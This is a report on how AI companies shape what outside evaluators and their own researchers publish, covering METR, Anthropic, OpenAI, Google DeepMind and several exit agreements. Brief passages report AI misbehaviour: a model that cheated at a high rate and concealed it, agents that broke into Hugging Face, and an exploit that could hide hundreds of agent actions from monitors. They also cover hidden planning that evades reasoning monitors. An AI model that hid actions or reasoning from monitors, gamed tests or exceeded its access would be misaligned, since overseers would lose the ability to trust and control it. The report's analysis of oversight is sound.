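| May 2026, a section of Anthropic's February risk report | The section and some non-public evidence | Anthropic chose which evidence to publish | Internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, except in summary | METR did not review whether the omissions were appropriate |
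| May 2026, Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each company could redact its own non-public information | Some supporting details | No unmarked cut was important to the conclusions |
| June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post | Nothing whose loss METR considered a problem | No change to conclusions or tone |
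| August 2026, the Hugging Face incident | Six days at OpenAI, transcripts of the agents' work | OpenAI redacted non-public information | The redacted information, and the authors' original wording in places | Nothing else important to the conclusions is missing |
| October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact | All but a broad summary of a 61-page report | The evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |

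### What OpenAI's approval covered

The cut to the checklist probably deprived readers of more useful information than any other cut to the GPT-5 report. METR's tests showed what GPT-5 did, but METR needed OpenAI to confirm things the tests couldn't show. METR later used a similar checklist to ask Anthropic whether it had trained its model in a way that would hide an ability, and whether anyone had altered the written reasoning that evaluators read. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

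Sato's assurance that no redaction affected METR's conclusions reflects what METR believed after reading the full answers. Readers of the public version could not check those answers.

METR attached a notice about OpenAI's approval to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and used the same wording for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol post describes an informal understanding that OpenAI's staff would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not judge METR's view of the risks, although OpenAI's legal rights went further. Such an understanding is easy to keep while the two sides broadly agree, but it is hard to know whether OpenAI would keep to it if METR concluded, a week before a launch, that the model was too dangerous to release. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

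Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept to the understanding. METR reported that the model cheated at a high rate and had concealed misbehaviour, which OpenAI probably would not have chosen to publicise. But METR also concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and it called OpenAI's detection of the bad behaviour reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block the post.

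Companies also publish outside evaluators' findings in system cards, documents about new models that the companies write themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports on evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to include.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes a report on the risks of its own models and METR reviews it, so the company can withhold material from both its own report and METR's review.

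In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. From 20 August, a small team at METR could read both the full report and the version with Anthropic's planned cuts. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the extent of the cuts, the reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest in knowing, and whether they were relevant to any of METR's disagreements.

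METR found that the cuts were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. The cuts covered how the company filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that both applied.

METR asked for one improvement to the planned cuts, which covered Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR's own view of Opus 4 depended on that evidence. Anthropic then added a summary saying it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4. The estimate stayed secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

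This is much better than an ordinary redaction because METR, an outside evaluator, has read the missing passages and can say whether they matter. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, and Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic did not change it.

METR was also able to publish that Anthropic had revised parts of its report after METR asked for details about one of the company's claims. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious plans out of the reasoning that people monitor. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

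An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some of the problems and METR added some new issues to its list. Someone who compared only these reviews might conclude that Anthropic had persuaded METR to drop half its criticisms. They would also need the successive drafts of Anthropic's report to see why the counts changed, which makes it harder to measure how often a company's involvement changes what the public learns.

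METR found a partial remedy for its next review, published in March 2026. Anthropic had revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 between 11 February and 3 March, and METR published a review of each version. It recommends reading the review of the February version, because that review covers the report as METR first received it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but reported weak reasoning in several places.

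METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report raises another difficulty. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, yet the section relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring and on a survey of how staff used the model. The public report only summarised this evidence, so there were no redactions to assess, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. A company that writes its own report can avoid visible redactions by never including the sensitive material. According to its *Updates*, METR has continued these reviews, most recently on 5 November 2026.

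### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies had less control over publication than in METR's earlier work with them, but METR acknowledges that they kept some.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts from it METR could disclose. METR combined the facts it was allowed to disclose with public sources in a single report on the industry. No company had the right to approve that report.

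The companies received a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date. METR describes this as a courtesy and a notice, and says it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This is much shorter than the 30 to 60 days in university contracts, but the companies had already reviewed their confidential information at the previous stage.

A company could leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it approved the disclosure of any non-public information. METR calls this a silent exit. If five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after reading its private report, the public report would have covered only the other four. Readers would have had a more favorable picture of the industry and no sign that a company was missing. The option also gave each company some bargaining power, since METR would lose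 a participant if it pressed too hard. METR may have needed to offer silent exits to get four rivals to take part in something so new.

The redaction statement at the front of the report applies to all four companies. If a company had removed something important to METR's conclusions, METR could have qualified the statement or noted the cut in the text. METR decided what counted as important, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not consider them important enough to qualify the statement or note the cuts. Readers therefore cannot tell from the unqualified statement how much evidence the companies removed.

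METR also admits that its working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

The admission may describe little more than good editing, since any careful author drops weak and irrelevant claims. But if METR cut doubtful criticisms and kept equally doubtful praise, the report makes the companies look better than the evidence justified. The missing comparisons are a clearer loss, because hardly anyone else had private information from all four companies and could have told the public which of them was doing worse.

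Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, employees speaking for themselves may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They can say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a given kind of task, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The policy also warns against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. An evaluator needs rules like these to keep receiving confidential information, but they make it hard for its staff to correct public impressions they know are wrong.

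### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood had a harder task in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let them investigate how its agents had come to break into Hugging Face. The break-in was an embarrassing failure for OpenAI, and the whole industry was watching. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

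OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The two groups said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

METR had said that company involvement did not affect the tone of its GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and 2025 Anthropic reviews, so the edits to tone and emphasis in the Hugging Face report are a change. OpenAI's feedback may well have made the report fairer, since its staff knew the systems and could spot misleading sentences. But emphasis affects what readers and journalists take away from a long report, and the company under investigation had a say in it. Without the earlier draft, readers cannot tell whether the edits corrected unfair passages or only removed embarrassing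 ones.

Two researchers, one from each nonprofit, also spent three weeks that summer looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The evaluators agreed in advance to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, which OpenAI received in full. In the summary, they reported finding an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to Reuters, the evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

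Keeping the details of a security flaw private is sensible, at least until the company has fixed it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Disclosing that OpenAI had removed something, without saying what, seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

### The autumn promises

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators better terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, according to thezvi, Altman similarly pledged that OpenAI would take in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

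OpenAI published the principles behind its promise on 22 September. Under these principles, outside assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A company could follow all of these principles and still publish very little, because assessors who are free to reach their own conclusions may not be free to publish the evidence for them.

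On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October, weeks after the public promises, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

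The companies' replies confirm much of what the anonymous sources said, though the sources may have had a reason to pressure the companies during a negotiation. Anthropic acknowledged wanting approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's denial covers only approval of whole reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" as broadly as the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the restriction would cover most findings about an unreleased model.

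### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's tiers for outside evaluators, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can challenge those in public. METR, so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, has publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

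The main difference is therefore between the lowest tier and the middle one, where Anthropic no longer has a veto over publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A new evaluator thus has to earn Anthropic's trust while Anthropic can still block its reports, and it may feel that its first critical report will affect whether it moves up a tier. SecureBio's subject gives Anthropic an unusually good reason for caution, so it is hard to tell how much the veto is due to the subject and how much to the relationship being new.

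METR's terms partly fulfil Amodei's promise, since they give Anthropic no veto. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, and has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

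Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, before METR, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. An open letter from evaluators that autumn argued against such commercial ties. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and Faculty were still negotiating how Faculty would report its findings. The risk of losing a large client may make an evaluator careful even if the client has no veto.

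### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce and Apollo have described their publication terms in the most detail. Those terms are better than the terms of the summer's monitoring review in one important way, because both evaluators can tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception in its models. It takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI will see the report before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

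The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, so it could find a serious problem in it and be unable to tell the public. The board committee will receive the complete findings, so people other than the company's managers can compare them with the published version. But the committee still belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and has no stated duty to report any difference.

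Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. If OpenAI requires confidential evidence to be redacted, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

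Under a separate rule in the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team had skipped a safety check. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document recorded it, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's claim.

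Such a rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and a passing remark is poor evidence, but it gives OpenAI influence over the facts least likely to be written down. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

Critics of the programme mostly compared it with Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused it of quietly walking back the pledge. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such evaluations yet, that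 assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The critics are right about the pledge, at least for this first phase, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is too early to tell whether they are right about publication. Transluce's staff will not start until early December, so nobody outside the negotiations has yet seen what OpenAI will ask these assessors to remove.

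### When a trade secret is evidence of risk

The companies' main argument for control is that evaluators learn information that would be very valuable to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking very high valuations, and much of their value lies in methods that a rival could copy. Evaluators could leak information without meaning to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who review several companies could carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at work and can't easily leave behind, from one to another.

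Some safeguards against this don't restrict what evaluators write. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In the summer's monitoring review, the evaluators worked on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. *Expanding External Access* lists similar measures from other industries, including escorts and on-site reading rooms, and says they can probably contain the risk.

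These measures seem to address the worry about rivals better than control over publication does, because an evaluator who wanted to pass a training method to a competitor would not put it in a public report. Control over publication does address accidental disclosure, and evaluators mostly accept it for that purpose. METR, for example, has repeatedly called confidentiality review reasonable.

Evaluators object that a fact can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. In its 2025 checklist for Anthropic, for example, METR asked the company to confirm that its model did not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible word, or piece of a word, and the next. A model that did could perhaps plan something complicated without writing it down, and people monitoring its written reasoning would miss it. If a company found a more efficient design that worked this way,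 the design would be one of its most valuable secrets and also a reason to distrust its monitoring. Anthropic now keeps model architecture, among other subjects, off limits to METR.

A summary can sometimes satisfy both sides, as it did with the estimate of computing effort in the pilot sabotage report. An evaluator could also report that a design feature weakens monitoring without describing the feature. This works as long as the company agrees that the summary gives nothing away. If it doesn't agree, the outcome depends on who has the final say, which under the contract Reuters saw is the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

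### Who is missing from the series

Nearly every row of the table comes from METR, which publishes unusually full accounts of its terms. Other evaluators may well work under stricter terms that are not made public. METR also needs the companies' goodwill to maintain the relationships it describes. Its admissions about the Frontier Risk Report are therefore stronger evidence than its reassurances, since it had little to gain from making those admissions.

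The series also leaves out evaluators that never reached an agreement. An evaluator that walks away rather than accept a veto has no report to attach a statement to, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement before the talks began. Evaluators that a company turned down are missing too. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body it had worked with previously, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). An evaluator with fewer resources and no official standing could presumably lose its access with less press coverage.

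An evaluator can avoid these terms by testing a model after release without the company's help. METR did this in early 2025 with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it lists both evaluations as having had no company involvement. DeepSeek therefore could not edit the findings. But METR could test only what was available to the public. It had no private evidence about how the models were trained, and it could not warn anyone before they launched.

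Publication terms seem to have improved since 2025, at least for METR at Anthropic. Evaluators have also become more open about restrictions, so a count of published notices would show more restrictions in 2026 than in 2023 even if the contracts had steadily become less restrictive. METR, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since at least March 2023, acknowledges that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain reports for approval.

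## Reported cases inside AI companies

Researchers employed by an AI company see more of its models than outside evaluators do, but they usually have less control over what they publish. The company normally owns its staff's work, so it can stop a paper under an internal rule, without the kind of contract clause that universities and outside evaluators negotiate. Companies seldom publish these rules, so outsiders know about them mainly from employees who showed documents to reporters or explained why they had resigned.

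### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google added a second round of scrutiny for its scientists' papers, which it already checked for trade secrets and similar problems. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) carries a Reuters investigation of the policy, based on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020.

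Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. These included face analysis, content recommendation systems, China, the oil industry, bias in Google's own services, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google told staff on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Companies rarely admit that they restrict research to protect their reputation, so a page written for Google's own staff is unusually good evidence that reputation was a concern.

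Because the consultation came before the research, a discouraged researcher could drop a project without ever writing a draft. Google also stepped in later. In at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, and Reuters described changes to three papers:

| Subject | Draft | Published version | Evidence for the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarization, with a mention of YouTube | The systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content | Reuters saw a draft |
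| AI for understanding a foreign language | A plainer reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors used Google Translate, and a separate sentence mentions fixing inaccurate translations | One source |
| Language models that repeat private or copyrighted text from their training data | How this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No discussion of the legal risks | A person familiar with the matter |

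Evidence of this kind is unusual because it allows some comparison between drafts and published papers. The recommendation paper changed most. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products.

The other two papers lost less of their content. A careful reader of the translation paper could still tell that Google Translate had made mistakes. The third paper kept its main finding, that models can repeat personal data, after more than 100 emails between the researchers and the reviewers. Google had an understandable reason to cut the legal passage, since computer scientists can get the law wrong and an opponent could quote the passage in court, but cutting it protects Google whether or not the passage was correct.

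Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Its website said that its scientists had "substantial" freedom, and Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said that month that they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The three altered papers that Reuters reported would be a small share of that total, but Reuters may not have found every case, and the total doesn't include projects that researchers gave up after talking to the lawyers.

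Four Google staff researchers told Reuters in December 2020 that they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harms its technology might do. One was Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left earlier that month after Google ordered her not to publish a paper arguing that speech-mimicking AI could disadvantage marginalized groups. She says Google fired her for questioning the order, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, said the paper dwelled on potential harms and ignored efforts to address them.

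An academic reviewer might have made the same complaint, but authors rejected by one journal can submit to another. Gebru and her co-authors published the paper in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Her case is the best known from that period, but the three altered papers are stronger evidence about the sensitive-topics policy, because Reuters could not determine whether her paper went through that review.

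### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group into its AI laboratory DeepMind. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the combined company, Google DeepMind, then made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the opening of the report. The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors' models.

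ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that DeepMind's embargo lasts "up to" six months and that the company blocked some papers altogether. If six months is the maximum, a harmless paper might come out in weeks, whereas a fixed wait would delay every paper labelled strategic by the full six months. Six months is well over the 120 days at which Iowa State University starts to call a delay a restriction.

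According to ITdaily, DeepMind also blocked some papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the withheld work included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's secrets can't explain this, because the flaws were in other companies' products. A short delay would give the other company time to fix a flaw, but blocking the paper leaves that company's users unaware of it.

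DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it still shared a lot of research. According to Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, it also argued that the new rules helped researchers by telling them early what they could publish. This is a reasonable defence, since researchers could otherwise spend a year on a paper they can't publish. Early decisions also leave less evidence, as with Google's earlier consultations.

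Critics outside DeepMind expected the restrictions to do wide damage. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. Her worry extends beyond the reported embargo, which applied to strategic papers on generative AI. A DeepMind researcher gave a better example, saying they could not imagine the company publishing Google's 2017 "transformer" paper today. That paper introduced the design behind current language models, including those of Google's competitors.

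A month before the Financial Times report, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, gave a similar account under his own name. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and he blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers.

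Carlini said that he had managed to publish only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say", although outsiders might think he had had no trouble. Counting his papers would therefore have missed the problem, and a less senior researcher might not have dared to do the same. He also wanted scientific papers to be free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which suggests that reviewers were still asking for the kind of changes that Reuters found in 2020. But he chose not to make his specific complaints public, so his account supports the general claim that review became stricter but does not confirm the embargo.

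### OpenAI's policy and economics researchers

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years, and gave its publication review as one of three reasons. He had led the company's policy research and then advised its executives on whether they and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI's work by then attracted so much attention, and the company reviewed it from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important.

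His account is useful because he wasn't hostile to the rules. He had helped write several versions of them and thought a company could reasonably set some limits, though for him they had "become too much". He didn't name any paper that OpenAI had stopped. But if researchers run out of time or patience during a heavy review, their work can go unpublished even though nobody refused permission.

As Brundage left, OpenAI moved its economic research team, until recently part of his group, under its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. The report relied on four sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of the team had left over this reluctance.

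The main document in the case of Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at METR, is the farewell message he sent to colleagues in September 2025. Accounts of the message differ. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he wrote that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". The second version is milder, since a team can feel such a tension and still publish honest work.

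OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. That could be true even if it had also held back unwelcome results. The company's management structure gives some reason for concern because Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

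Publishing a favourable result doesn't show that the company withheld an unfavourable one. None of these accounts identifies a finished paper that OpenAI blocked, so the evidence is weaker than for Google in 2020, when Reuters had a draft. OpenAI might also reasonably want strong evidence before publishing a forecast of large job losses. A fair test would be whether it asks for equally strong evidence before publishing an estimate of time saved.

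### Companies that state their limits openly

In *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024), managers at two companies described on the record what they withhold from publication. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, withholds proprietary training data and some ways of improving performance, for both business and safety reasons. ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data and sometimes files for intellectual property protection first.

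ServiceNow's practice can help readers because other researchers can repeat an experiment on public data. But results on public data may not reflect how the product performs for customers. Both companies' limits apply mostly to capability research, where commercial secrecy is easiest to defend. The reported DeepMind and OpenAI cases include findings from which the public would have learned about a product's weaknesses or harm to workers.

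Anthropic makes a similar distinction, as far as Carlini could tell before he joined. After talking with its staff for more than twenty hours, he concluded that it keeps its methods for training the best models private but treats safety as research and publishes it. He admitted he had received special treatment and didn't know whether another researcher would get the same assurances. His account is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic offered one well-known recruit, but much weaker evidence of how it treats other researchers.

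### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a non-disparagement clause or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Such a clause can continue for life, while internal review stops applying to a researcher's new work when they leave.

The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes her description on his blog. It forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or who broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

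The ban on mentioning the agreement made its effects harder to notice. If a former employee had dropped a critical paper to protect their equity, they could not have explained why without breaking the agreement.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit agreements. It was still unclear in June, when Engadget published *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, whether the terms bound some people who had left earlier.

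The open letter came from 13 current and former employees with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise their concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked the companies:

- not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about safety
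- to support an anonymous way of alerting the public and regulators to risks
- to allow a culture of open criticism
- to avoid non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking out

OpenAI responded in a statement to Bloomberg that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The letter's four demands would help someone who wanted to warn the public, but they didn't include a right to publish research. A company could accept all four and still refuse to approve an employee's paper on how many jobs AI might replace.

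### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

More than two years after the OpenAI story, a similar clause in Google DeepMind's British contracts became public. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said that, in principle, she could never criticise Google.

On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for disclosures protected by whistleblower law, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The Washington Post then reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees. The public text and the Post's review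 leave little doubt that the clause exists. It is less clear how many people signed it, since only some of the British staff who checked their contracts found it.

Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google's terms for new hires no longer included the part of the clause that applied after employment. According to NDTV, Google also said it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

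These concessions affect new and existing staff differently. A new employee can apparently criticise Google after leaving, but not while working there. Someone who joined earlier still has the lifetime clause in their contract, along with a promise Google made internally. An English court might hold Google to that promise if a former employee had relied on it, but few people would want to pay for a lawsuit to test this. The employees who spoke to the Post wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too.

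The dispute began over military work, but the clause also matters for ordinary research. If a study found that Gemini gives worse medical advice than a competitor's model, Google could treat the finding as criticism. Without a written release, a university that hires a former DeepMind scientist might prefer that the scientist study a safer topic.

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that employees could raise concerns safely and that the company had strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Internal channels may solve a problem inside the company, but they don't give the public any evidence. The signatories of the 2024 letter had made a similar complaint.

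### What whistleblower law protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. It also covers former workers. Kirsch objected that the clause had no exception for such disclosures. The exception applies in court even if Google leaves it out, so the omission matters mainly to employees who read the contract without a lawyer. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

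The section removes the clause only where it would block a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must convey information, and the worker must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health and safety, damage to the environment, or the concealment of any of these. Liguori's remark to the BBC that she felt "ashamed to work at Google" expresses an opinion and would probably not qualify by itself.

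British law makes it fairly easy for a worker to take a concern to the employer, a lawyer or the appropriate regulator, but sets extra conditions for telling a newspaper or the public. In general, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have a reason for going public, such as having already told the employer. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are less strict when the failure is exceptionally serious.

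Suppose a researcher finds that a company's medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses, reports it internally, and goes to a newspaper after the company does nothing. That disclosure has a good chance of legal protection, which would void a lifetime ban on criticism as far as it covered the disclosure. Suppose a colleague finds that the same chatbot translates Polish less accurately than a competitor's. Customers may be interested, but the ban could still apply to disclosing this finding because a poor translation usually breaks no law and endangers nobody.

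Much of the research in the reported cases resembles the translation finding. A company can legally have a weaker model than its competitors or sell a product that may put people out of work. The passage about European privacy law that Google's reviewers cut comes closest to the British list, but its authors would still have needed to connect the risk to an actual or likely breach. Whistleblower law can protect a person who reveals wrongdoing, but it doesn't require an employer to let its scientists publish their results.

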